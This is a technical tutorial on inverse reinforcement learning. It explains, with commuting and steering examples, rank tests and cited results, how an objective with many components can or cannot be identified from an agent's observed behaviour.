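# Recovering an agent's objective from its behaviour when the objective has many parts

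## What it means to recover an objective from behaviour

A driver takes the motorway to work every morning. It is the quickest route, and because it has no hills or traffic lights, it also uses the least fuel. She may want to save time, fuel, or both. Each objective leads to the same drive, so a neighbour who watched her set off every morning for a year still could not tell which one she had.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Control engineers call the same task inverse optimal control. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists had begun working on much the same problem in the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture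 Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two fields' most common models are the same model. The problem interests labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers, engineers who want a car to drive as an expert does, and psychologists who study how a mouse moves through a maze.

Real objectives usually have several parts. The driver may weigh time against fuel, dislike tolls, refuse to speed, and stop for petrol only when the tank is low. In this report, her *objective* is everything her behaviour aims at, a *component* is one separate part of it (a weighted term, a penalty, a constraint, a condition, or a distinct goal), and the *observer* is the person or algorithm trying to infer the objective. How do the number and kind of components affect the observer's chances of inferring the objective?

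### Agents, rewards and weights

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in a *state* (the junction the driver has reached), takes an *action* (the turn she makes there), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both. Her *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which she chooses an action in each state. A *reward function* r gives each state and action a number, and the agent tries to make the long-run sum of these numbers large:

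r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the components are weighted terms, the reward function has the form

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a)

where the *features* φ are measurable quantities and the *weights* w are the numbers that multiply them. If φ₁ is minutes, φ₂ is litres of fuel, and the weights are −1 and −5, the driver will accept up to five extra minutes to save a litre. The observer does not know the weights, and often does not know which features matter either, so the work starts from a *candidate list*: the features the observer allows for, some of which may mean nothing to the agent.

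To get from rewards to behaviour the observer also needs an assumption about how well the agent chooses. Write Q(s,a) for the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and does the best it can from then on. A *perfectly optimal* agent takes only actions with the highest Q. A *noisily rational* agent takes better actions more often, with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β)

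where the sum runs over all the actions b open to it and the *noise level* β sets how random it is. Suppose two roads have values −30 and −32. At β = 2 the driver takes the better road on 73% of mornings, at β = 0.5 on 98%, and at β = 10 on only 55%. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms in the field assume one of these two agents, or a close relative of the noisy one that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. People match none of the three exactly, and an observer who does not know how the agent plans has a further problem on top of everything below.

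### The consistent set

The *consistent set* contains all the objectives that would have produced exactly the observed behaviour. An objective is *identifiable* when this set contains only that objective and, possibly, some stated harmless variants of it.

For a perfectly optimal agent Ng and Russell worked out what the set looks like. In every state, the action the agent takes must have a Q at least as high as each action it passes up. Once the policy is fixed, Q is a linear function of the rewards, so each of these requirements is a linear inequality. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole system as

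(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a,

where R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the agent's own policy and P_a those under action a. With 100 states and four actions this comes to 300 inequalities on 100 unknown numbers. That sounds like plenty, but inequalities cut out a region with flat sides, and the region normally contains a great many points besides the true one.

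Some of those points differ from the truth in how many components they have. Amin and Singh draw a small maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may have a one-part objective, with a large reward at x and none elsewhere, or a two-part objective that adds a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to x includes it. Both objectives produce the same policy in that maze, so watching the agent there can't distinguish them. Moving the walls can distinguish them, because in a rearranged maze the agent goes to y instead when x is 11 or more steps away and y is within four.

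Success depends on what the observer wants to recover. The observer cannot recover the exact objective, including its numerical values, for reasons explained next. A more modest aim is to recover the objective up to harmless changes, such as a change of units. Or the observer may only want an objective good enough to predict what the agent will do in another situation, such as when the motorway closes. Prediction is not an easy version of the task, because an objective can fit everything the agent did in one situation and fail badly in another.

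### Ambiguities that exist with any number of components

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one observed. It is therefore always consistent with the behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent, and Amin and Singh point out that observing the agent in more environments never rules it out. Ng and Russell noticed this degenerate solution at the outset and proposed choosing the reward that maximises the margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. This rule is sensible, but the penalty pushes most of the rewards to zero and so favours objectives with few parts, whether or not the agent's objective has few.

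Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change how a perfectly optimal agent behaves. Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't either, as long as the process never ends. In Amin and Singh's example, four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) give the agent the same incentives as rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which come from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. If some paths end sooner than others, adding a positive constant to the reward at each step favours longer paths and can change the agent's behaviour.

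*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious and does more damage. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the process ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the discounted added terms are summed along a path, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This changes the total reward of every path from the same start by the same amount, so it doesn't change which path is best.

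A driver's commute has three states: home, café and office. She can go straight to the office, where the commute ends, or stop at the café first. Her objective has one component, a reward of 10 for arriving with a coffee. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(home) = 2, Φ(café) = 5 and Φ(office) = 0.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| Home to café | 0 | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
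| Café to office | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

Under the original reward, going straight to the office is worth 0 and going by the café is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the new one, the totals are −2 and 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. Both have dropped by 2, so the gap is still 9 and the driver still stops for coffee. But an observer who read the new rewards literally would conclude that she dislikes going straight to work, likes the café and also enjoys arriving with a cup, which makes three components when she has only one. The middle column taken alone assigns a non-zero number to every move but makes both routes worth −2, so an agent with that objective has no preference between them. Behaviour therefore does not determine even the *number* of components without further assumptions.

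Noise in the agent's choices helps the observer, which may seem the wrong way round. A perfectly optimal driver who always takes the better road shows only that it is better. A noisily rational one shows by how much, because the formula above inverts:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = β ln[π(a|s)/π(b|s)]

With β = 2, a split of 73 mornings to 27 gives back the gap of 2 between the roads. The all-zero reward now drops out as soon as the agent favours any action, since an agent with nothing at stake would choose uniformly at random. Positive scaling drops out too, provided the observer knows β. (If not, doubling the rewards and doubling β leaves every probability where it was.)

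The ambiguity from shaping remains, because the observer learns how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of the difference comes from reward now and how much from reward later. It is the only ambiguity left when rewards depend on the state and action and the observer knows the transition probabilities, γ and β. Kang credits the proof to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), for economic models, and to Cao and colleagues, for inverse reinforcement learning, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the result from finite sets of states to continuous ones, where the observer also cannot recover the rewards of situations the agent reaches with probability zero.

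### Ambiguous for what purpose?

Whether any of this matters depends on what the observer means to do with the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned that thought into a framework. Treat the source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see if it were the true one, for instance a policy. Treat the intended use as another function g, which takes a reward function and returns what the observer wants to compute. Two reward functions with the same f are indistinguishable from the data. The ambiguity is harmless for the use when

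f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. Suppose the data are a noisily rational agent's choices and the use is to find the best policy in the same environment. Everything in the consistent set then recommends the same policies, and the observer can pick any member. Turn it round, and try to predict a noisy agent's choices from watching a perfect one, and the condition fails, because the perfect agent never showed the size of the gaps.

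A reward that fits an agent's behaviour in one environment can give wrong predictions in another. In the café example, suppose the observer has attached the new rewards to the driver's turns, with −2 for the office turn and 2.5 for the café turn. One morning, roadworks divert the café road straight to the office. The driver is now indifferent between the turns, since neither gets her a coffee, but the observer confidently predicts that she will take the café road. Predictions can also fail when rewards depend on where a move lands the agent. Suppose a street jams on half of all mornings and the driver's reward is −10 in a jam and 0 otherwise. A reward of −10 on clear mornings and 0 in jams would have the same average, −5, and would produce the same driving. In a city where such streets jam nine mornings in ten, the expected rewards would be −9 and −1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general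 version of this: for any action whose consequences differ between the old environment and the new, the data do not constrain its expected reward in the new one at all. Their theorem requires rewards that depend on the landing state, as they acknowledge, but the roadworks example shows that predictions can fail even without such rewards.

Fewer changes to the reward are therefore harmless as its uses get wider. In one fixed environment, all potential shaping is harmless. Amin and Singh require the same optimal behaviour in *every* environment, with rewards that depend only on the state, which leaves only positive scaling and constant shifts. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh split the reward into a part the person carries from task to task, such as courtesy to other road users, and a known part for the current task, such as parking the car. Scaling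 the first part can then change behaviour. If the weight on courtesy doubles while the reward for parking stays the same, the driver may give up a space she would have taken. Only the constant shift is still harmless, and they regard it as a matter of notation.

The framework has a weakness, which is that it returns only a yes or a no. If any two reward functions in the consistent set give different answers for a use, the use fails the test, even when the difference hardly matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the size of the possible loss instead. For each decision the observer might take, they find the largest loss under any reward function in the consistent set, and then choose the decision for which this worst case is smallest. The remaining loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use. It is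 zero for the neighbour who only wants to predict tomorrow's drive on the same roads, but it could be large for a dealer deciding whether to offer the driver a slow, fuel-efficient car, since "time only" and "fuel only" are both still in the set. They add that most existing methods skip this step, pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the truth.

### Three meanings of "more components"

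It is easy to say that an objective with more components is harder to recover, and the sentence can mean at least three things.

An objective can have many parts because the agent cares about many things. One driver might care only about time, while another cares about time, fuel and scenery. Suppose both are noisily rational, and the observer uses the same list of ten candidate features for each. Two sets of weights then produce the same behaviour exactly when the difference between their rewards is a shaping term. Whether this can happen depends on the features and the roads, not on the true weights, and can be checked with the rank test from linear algebra. The objective of a driver who cares about one feature is therefore exactly as ambiguous as that of a driver who cares about all ten. This does not hold for perfectly optimal drivers, for whom the size of the set of consistent objectives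 can vary with the true objective.

Having many parts can also mean that the observer's list of candidate parts is longer, while the driver's objective stays the same. Any weights that fitted the behaviour before will still fit if the added parts get zero weight, so a longer list can enlarge the set of weights consistent with the behaviour but never shrink it. However, a short list may omit something the driver cares about, such as scenery. The observer may then find that no weights fit or, worse, find weights that fit but misdescribe her objective.

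Having many parts can also mean that the objective includes something other than a weight times a feature, such as a rule against toll roads, an instruction to "refuel when the tank is low", or a second goal that the driver refuses to trade against the first. How much such a part adds to the ambiguity depends on the kind of part and the kind of agent. A perfectly optimal driver who always has a free road available will drive the same way under a heavy enough weight on tolls as under an outright ban, so the observer cannot tell a strong dislike from a rule. A noisily rational driver makes the two distinguishable, at least in principle, because she will eventually take the toll road under any finite weight but never under a ban.

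## When extra weighted terms make an objective ambiguous

The observer can add some features to the candidate list and still recover the same weights, but adding others makes several weights unrecoverable at once, including weights that were easy to recover with the shorter list.

### Three roads, then four

Each morning a driver chooses between a ring road and two quiet alternatives, B and C. B runs along the river and C passes a bakery. She is noisily rational with β = 1, and over many mornings she takes B 66.5% of the time, C 24.5% and the ring road 9%. The difference between two roads' rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, so B's reward is higher than the ring road's by ln(66.5/9) ≈ 2 and C's is higher by ln(24.5/9) ≈ 1.

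If the observer's list contains only the river and the bakery, the only weights that fit are 2 for the river and 1 for the bakery. The observer might then add quietness to the list.

| Road | River | Bakery | Quiet | Reward relative to the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights must satisfy w₁ + w₃ = 2 and w₂ + w₃ = 1, which is two equations in three unknowns. Every triple of the form

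(2 − t, 1 − t, t)

solves them, whatever the number t. With t = 0 the driver likes the river and the bakery and doesn't care about quiet. With t = 1 she likes the river and the quiet, and the bakery means nothing to her. With t = 3 the weights are (−1, −2, 3), so she dislikes the river, dislikes the bakery even more, and puts up with both for the sake of a quiet road. The observer has lost even the signs of the weights, and this includes the two that the shorter list seemed to settle.

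None of this affects predictions about the same three roads. If C closes, every value of t gives the same odds between B and the ring road. But suppose the council opens road D, which is quiet and has neither river nor bakery. Its features are (0, 0, 1), so its reward is t. The driver will take it on 8% of mornings if t = 0 and on 64% if t = 3. Once D is open, the ambiguity also disappears, because the log-odds of D against the ring road are exactly t. (This depends on the noise. A perfectly optimal driver would take B every day, and the opening of D would show only whether t is above or below 2.)

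Whether the weights are ambiguous depends on how the roads combine the features, not just on how many features there are. Suppose now that B has only the river, C only the bakery and D only the quiet. There are still three features, and each road's log-odds against the ring road equals one of the weights. Adding quietness to the list creates no ambiguity, because no road combines it with another feature. But if every road had either both a river view and a bakery or neither, we could not recover separate weights for even those two features.

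A single choice among m roads yields m − 1 independent log-odds, so the observer can recover at most m − 1 weights from it. With m − 1 or fewer weights, whether the observer can recover them all depends on how the features overlap on those roads.

### From one choice to a sequence

On a real commute the driver makes a series of choices, and each one affects which choices come next. Potential shaping is then a second source of ambiguity. For a noisy agent whose rewards are otherwise unrestricted, a short proof shows that no other source remains and gives a formula for every reward in the consistent set.

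The theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* concerns the agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Write V(s) for the value of a state, meaning everything this agent expects from s onwards, bonus included. For this agent V(s) = β ln Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β). Two equations then hold:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Q(s,a) = β ln π(a|s) + V(s)

The upper one splits Q into reward now and value later, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The lower one is the agent's choice rule after taking logarithms. Setting the right-hand sides equal gives

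r(s,a) = β ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Every reward that fits the behaviour must have this form. The observer knows π, P, γ and β, but not V, and replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. We can check this by setting Q(s,a) = β ln π(a|s) + v(s). The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the formula for V gives back v, and both equations hold. Since γ is below 1, no other value function satisfies them. The terms containing v are potential shaping, with −v as the potential. The rewards that fit the behaviour are therefore β ln π plus any shaping term.

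For the plain noisily rational agent, which ignores the bonus when it looks ahead, β ln π(a|s) becomes β ln[π(a|s)/π(a*|s)], where a* is the action the agent takes most often in s. The shaping terms are the same.

The driver who stops for coffee shows how a careless choice of v can distort the recovered reward. Her only reward was 10 for arriving at the office with a cup, and γ was 0.9. If β = 3, she goes by the café on 95% of mornings. An observer who sets v to zero gets a reward of −9.15 for the direct road, −0.15 for the café road and 0 for the coffee, and so attributes her choice to a strong dislike of the direct road. Setting v to 9.15 at home and 10 at the café recovers the true rewards. This mistake is common. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that many methods tacitly treat the agent as myopic, which amounts to assuming that v is constant.

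With n states and m actions, there are nm rewards to find. The policy provides only m − 1 independent numbers in each state, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so it provides n(m − 1) in all. That leaves n dimensions of the reward undetermined, one for each value v(s). In a town with 100 states and four actions, the observer has to work out 400 rewards from 300 numbers.

All this assumes that the agent tries every action now and then. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions worth 0 and 2. An agent with the usual randomness bonus takes the better action 88% of the time, and the observer can recover the gap between the two values. With a bonus that depends on the squares of the probabilities, the agent takes the better action every time, so the observer can't tell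 whether the worse one is worth 0, −5 or −500.

### A test for a list of features

An observer who allows any reward is in effect using nm features, one for each state-action pair, which is n too many. A shorter list can remove the excess, and we can check whether it does by applying linear algebra to three tables of numbers.

- Φ has one row for each pair of state and action and one column for each of the k features, so Φw lists the rewards that the weights w produce. (In the previous section Φ was a potential. Here v has that role.)
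- E has the same rows and one column for each state. The row for (s,a) has a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere.
- P also has one column for each state, and its row for (s,a) contains the probabilities of landing in each of them.

The product (E − γP)v lists v(s) minus γ times the expected v of the next state, for every state and action. So the columns of E − γP, added together in all possible proportions, give every shaping term. The *rank* of a table is the number of columns that remain after deleting those that are combinations of the others. For an agent without constraints, the test from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour is

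rank[Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + rank(E − γP)

where the left side is the rank of the two tables placed side by side. If the equality holds, no combination of the features is a shaping term (apart from the reward that is zero everywhere), and the observer can recover the reward Φw exactly. If the left side falls short, the shortfall is the number of independent ways in which the reward could change without any change in behaviour.

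Recovering the reward determines the weights only if the columns of Φ are also independent (rank Φ = k). Since E − γP always has rank n when γ is below 1, the two requirements together are equivalent to rank[Φ, E − γP] = k + n.

For example, suppose a delivery driver is always either at home or in town. Every hour she either stays where she is or drives to the other place, and this continues forever, with γ = 0.9.

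| State and action | Fuel | Time in town | E − γP, home column | E − γP, town column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Home, drive | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Town, stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Town, drive | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so the rank is 4 and the observer can recover both weights. The next example keeps fuel on the list but replaces time in town with something else.

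| Features on the list | rank Φ | rank(E − γP) | Rank of both together | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, time in town | 2 | 2 | 4 | Both weights |
| Fuel, money spent on fuel | 1 | 2 | 3 | The reward, but not how it divides between the two |
| Fuel, progress towards town | 2 | 2 | 3 | Only the weight on fuel |
| Fuel, a fixed cost per hour | 2 | 2 | 3 | Only the weight on fuel |

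Each list has two features, but we can recover both weights from only one of the lists. Extra terms also differ in which weights they make unrecoverable. Progress and the hourly cost are pure shaping terms, so their own weights are lost, but the weight on fuel can still be recovered. In the road example, adding quietness made the weights on the river and the bakery unrecoverable, along with its own.

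As with the single choice, the number of weights the observer can recover is limited. The two tables together have only nm rows, so k + n can't exceed nm, and the observer can recover at most n(m − 1) weights. That limit is two for the delivery driver and 300 for the town with 100 states and four actions. An objective can be fully identifiable with 300 well-separated terms, but may not be if its only term is a shaping term.

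*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the standard fitting loss is flat in exactly the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the agent's behaviour. An algorithm can stop anywhere along such a direction, and more observations of the same agent in the same environment won't narrow down where it stops.

A list of terms that passes the test helps the observer predict what the agent will do when conditions change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, to predict the agent's behaviour under arbitrary small changes to the transition probabilities, the observer must know the reward up to a constant. Behaviour in one endless task doesn't reveal that much when the reward is unrestricted, but it does when the reward is built from a list that passes. This relies on assuming that the list is complete, and the test doesn't check whether the driver also cares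 about something that isn't on it.

### Terms that fail

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes shaping terms without using matrices. A term is a shaping term exactly when, in every state, all actions leave the agent with the same expected future total of that term, whatever policy it follows afterwards. The agent's choices therefore can't change that expected total. For example, if a driver hates Mondays but has to drive on all of them, her driving won't reveal her dislike.

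Duplicate features cause ambiguity because they make the columns of Φ linearly dependent. If the price of petrol is constant, litres burnt and money spent on petrol are the same feature in different units, and the observer can recover only their joint effect. If the price varies between stations, the two features are no longer proportional.

A term that combines other terms creates the same ambiguity. Suppose the list has driving time, waiting time and total time, with weights a, b and c. A minute of driving then has a total weight of a + c and a minute of waiting has b + c, and behaviour can reveal only those two sums. The original three roads have the same problem, since "quiet" equals "river" plus "bakery" on all of them. With the times, the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, because total time is driving plus waiting on every possible road and so all the weights that fit give the same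 predictions everywhere. But "quiet" equals "river" plus "bakery" only by accident, and this fails on road D, where weights that fit the first three roads can give different predictions.

A *progress bonus* rewards the agent for getting closer to its destination. Suppose there is no discounting, and the driver earns 1 for each kilometre she gets closer to the office and loses 1 for each kilometre she gets farther away. A direct route might take her from 6 km away to 3 and then to 0, for bonuses of 3 and 3. A detour might take her from 6 to 8, then to 4, then to 0, for bonuses of −2, 4 and 4. Both add up to 6, as does every other route from her house to the office. Engineers like such bonuses because they can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Since the best behaviour is the same with or without the bonus, an observer can't tell from it whether there was one.

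With discounting, the bonus is a shaping term only if it uses the agent's own discount factor. Let d(s) be the distance from the office. The undiscounted bonus is d(s) minus the expected d(s′), which equals

[d(s) − γ E d(s′)] − (1 − γ) E d(s′)

where E in front of d(s′) stands for the expected value. The part in brackets is shaping. What remains is a slight dislike of being far from the office, worth 0.05 at a distance of 5 km if γ = 0.99. The list may then pass the test, since ranks take no account of size, but the observer would need a great deal of data to make use of it.

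In a task that never ends, a fixed penalty per step is also a shaping term. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting v = 10 everywhere makes the shaping term 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 at every step. If the delivery driver finds every hour equally tedious, she will still drive exactly as she would if she didn't.

If she can quit, the state she enters has value zero, because nothing follows it. For an hourly cost to be a shaping term at home, staying there for ever requires v(home) − 0.9 v(home) = 1, so v(home) = 10. Quitting requires v(home) − 0 = 1, so v(home) = 1. No v satisfies both, so her behaviour can now reveal the cost, because a driver who finds the hours tedious will quit sooner. This depends on her choices affecting the number of steps. If the shift ends at six o'clock whatever she does, her behaviour still doesn't reveal an hourly cost.

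In the last case, the reward depends only on where the agent is, so the list has n features, one for each state. Kang shows that the observer can recover all of them up to a shared constant if there is no non-constant function v whose expected value after the next move is the same for every action the agent could take. On most maps no such v exists. A chessboard on which every move goes to an adjacent square is an exception. Each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so if v is 1 on black and −1 on white, its next value doesn't depend on the move. An agent that prefers black squares spends every second step on one whatever it does. If it may also stay where it is, it can remain on a black square, and the observer can then detect the preference.

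### Tasks with a deadline

So far the agent has had no fixed deadline. Now suppose it has exactly T steps and knows how many are left, and the reward for each state and action doesn't change over time. At the last step there is no future, so the agent's choices reveal only differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, they also reflect the value of the next state. By comparing the agent's choices in the same state with different amounts of time left, the observer can start to separate immediate from future reward. In the endless task, no amount of observation could do this for an unrestricted reward.

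Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the separation is complete for an agent with the randomness bonus, a single starting state and moves that always have the intended result. With β = 1, such an agent follows each possible path with probability proportional to exp(total reward of the path). The ratio between two paths' frequencies therefore gives the difference between their total rewards, so the observer knows every path's total reward up to one shared constant.

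What remains is to split the totals into rewards for single steps. Without discounting, this is a system of linear equations,

A r = R

where R lists the totals of the paths, r lists the unknown rewards, and A counts how often each path uses each pair of state and action. The system has a unique solution when the rank of A equals the number of such pairs, so the available paths have to be varied enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the equations become AΦw = R and there are only k unknowns. The observer can then recover the weights unless some combination of the features has the same total on every path. The choice between three roads was a problem of this kind with paths one step long.

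Kim and colleagues translate the condition on A into a condition on the map. Suppose the agent can get from every state-action pair to every other. Then, for long enough deadlines, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant exactly when there is some number T₀ such that the agent can reach every pair from the start in exactly T₀ steps. A deadline of at least 2T₀ is long enough. The chessboard doesn't meet this condition, because after an even number of steps the agent is always on the colour it started from. Adding one place where the agent can stand still fixes this, since the agent can waste a step there and arrive at any other place one step later. Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values in a maze with cheese, traps and the scent of other mice should build the maze so that the mouse can stay put.

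Their result requires deterministic transitions. They describe an environment in which every action sends the agent to a random state, and one state carries an extra reward of 10. The agent cannot reach that state more often, so it acts at random, just as it would if all states were equally good. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* extends the result to random transitions, but its condition involves every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the deadline.

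Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found a polynomial-time check for whether the reward is identifiable. They write the formula for r once for each time step, stack the equations into one large matrix, and compute the dimension of the set of reward changes that leave the policy unchanged. If the dimension is 1, only the constant is free. They tried this on a five by five grid with a deadline of 15 steps, where a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. On the open grid, only the constant was free. When they removed the chance of staying in place, every move took the agent to a cell of the opposite colour, as on a chessboard, and the reward was no longer identifiable. They also built a wall that forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to go straight up the left-hand column.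 The rewards along that column became free, because the agent had to pass through those cells whatever their rewards were.

Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks in the walled grid, a burger joint and a charging station, and restricted the reward to a weighted sum of the distances to them. With this restriction, the observer could recover the reward exactly in three of the four placements they tried. In the other, a combination of the two distances had the same value in every cell, so the observer could recover the reward only up to an added constant.

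They also count that placement as identifiable, because their definition ignores constant differences in reward. This is reasonable for someone who wants to recover the reward but misleading for someone who wants the weights. If the landmarks are in opposite corners of the grid, the two distances add up to 8 in every cell. Raising both weights by the same amount then changes the reward only by a constant, so behaviour reveals only the difference between the weights. An agent that loves burgers will take the same paths as one that hates charging stations. If the charging station is in an adjacent corner instead, the distances no longer add up to a constant.

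### Preferring the simplest objective

When a list fails, the observer can still pick one objective from the consistent set by some rule. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, which always gives a single answer. They call this answer a representative of the set and say it does not resolve the ambiguity. Because the number of components is in question, a more tempting rule is to prefer the objective with the fewest.

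*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) starts with an agent that walks from A to B, which it may do because it likes B or because it dislikes A. The paper considers rewards that change over time, which are more ambiguous because v can differ at every step. It searches for the smallest set of features that could explain the policy, without knowing the features in advance. Requiring few features restricts the possible explanations when the reward changes, since the same few features have to account for many different rewards. The requirement has no effect if the reward stays the same, because the whole reward function can serve as a single feature with weight 1. The number of components in an objective is meaningful only relative to a list that the observer has fixed beforehand.

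Even with a fixed list of features, the rule may not identify a single objective. On the three roads, the weights (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2) all fit, and each has two nonzero weights. No single feature fits, so the three tie for simplest. A driver with the first set of weights likes the bakery, one with the second is indifferent to it, and one with the third avoids it.

Penalties on the size of the weights do break the tie. The sum of the absolute weights and the sum of their squares are both smallest at t = 1, so either penalty selects (1, 0, 1) whatever the true value of t. These weights describe a driver who likes the river and the quiet equally and has no interest in bread. The prediction for road D is then 20% of mornings, but the correct figure is 8% if the true value of t is 0 and 64% if it is 3.

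## How much behaviour each extra term requires

A term that passes the rank test may still require a lot of behaviour to recover. The test assumes that the agent's policy is known, but a real observer has only a few seconds of movement or a few weeks of commuting to go on. Each extra candidate term increases the amount of behaviour needed, and the size of the increase depends partly on what the observer can see. For example, a driver's steering is far more informative than her choice of road, because she can turn the wheel by any amount but has only a handful of roads to choose from.

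### Equations from small corrections

Control engineers usually describe an agent as making a *cost* small, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Suppose a driver's car has drifted 80 cm to the right of the centre of its lane on a long road. She brings it back to 40 cm, then 20, then 10, and keeps halving the distance. Write xₖ for the distance after step k and uₖ for the correction she makes in that step, so that xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + uₖ and the corrections are −40, −20 and −10. The observer's list has two features, squared distance and squared correction, so the cost of a step is

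a xₖ² + b uₖ²

Now imagine that she had steered very slightly differently at step 2. Per centimetre of change, the steering cost changes by 2b × (−20) = −40b and the distance cost by 2a × 20 = 40a. Every later position shifts too, and we can call the effect on all the later costs λ without knowing how large it is. If her steering was optimal, no small change could improve it, so these effects must cancel. A small change at step 1 shifts the car at both steps, which gives another equation:

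Step 1: 120a − 80b + λ = 0

Step 2: 40a − 40b + λ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 80a = 40b, so b = 2a. After two steps, the observer knows that steering has twice the weight of distance. The observer has learned this without seeing the rest of the drive and without any help from noise in the driver's choices, since the driver is optimal.

Wanxin Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, turned this reasoning into a general method. (Some letters now change meaning: r is the number of candidate features, n the number of variables that describe the state, and m the number of controls the agent can adjust.) Each observed step gives m equations, one for each control. An equation adds up the direct effect of a small change in that control, its effect through the later states the observer sees, and its effect on everything after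 the observations end. The unknowns are the r weights and n values of λ, one for each state variable. With l observed steps this makes ml equations, and the *recovery matrix* H holds their coefficients:

H [w; λ] = 0

Multiplying any solution by a constant gives another solution, so if the list contains everything the agent cares about, the rank of H can be at most r + n − 1. When the rank reaches that number, all the solutions lie on one line. The observer then has the weights up to scale, and any feature that means nothing to the agent comes out with a weight of zero. Since each step adds at most m to the rank, the observer needs at least

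⌈(r + n − 1)/m⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the driver this is (2 + 1 − 1)/1 = 2.

Suppose the observer also wonders whether she prefers one side of the lane, and adds a cost c xₖ to the list. The minimum rises to three steps, and the equations have these coefficients:

| Step | Squared distance (a) | Squared correction (b) | Side of the lane (c) | Later costs (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
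| 1 | 140 | −80 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | −40 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | −20 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting neighbouring rows gives 80a − 40b + c = 0 and 40a − 20b + c = 0, which together force b = 2a and c = 0, so the driver has no preference between the sides. Two steps would have given the observer only the first equation, which a driver with a = 1, b = 3 and c = 40 also satisfies. The observer therefore needs a third step to rule out a preference.

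Other candidates are beyond recovery at any length. Replace the side of the lane with 2xₖuₖ, a penalty for steering away from the centre. Because

2xₖuₖ = uₖ² + xₖ² − xₖ₋₁²

and the last two terms telescope along the road, this candidate is squared correction plus a shaping term. The observer can recover only the sum of its weight and b, however long the drive. Wanxin Jin and colleagues prove the general version. If some other combination of the listed features would also make the whole trajectory optimal, the rank stays below r + n − 1 wherever the observations start and however long they last. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) has a very small example: an agent that always chooses the action 0 is optimal for the cost a² and also for a⁴, where a is the action.

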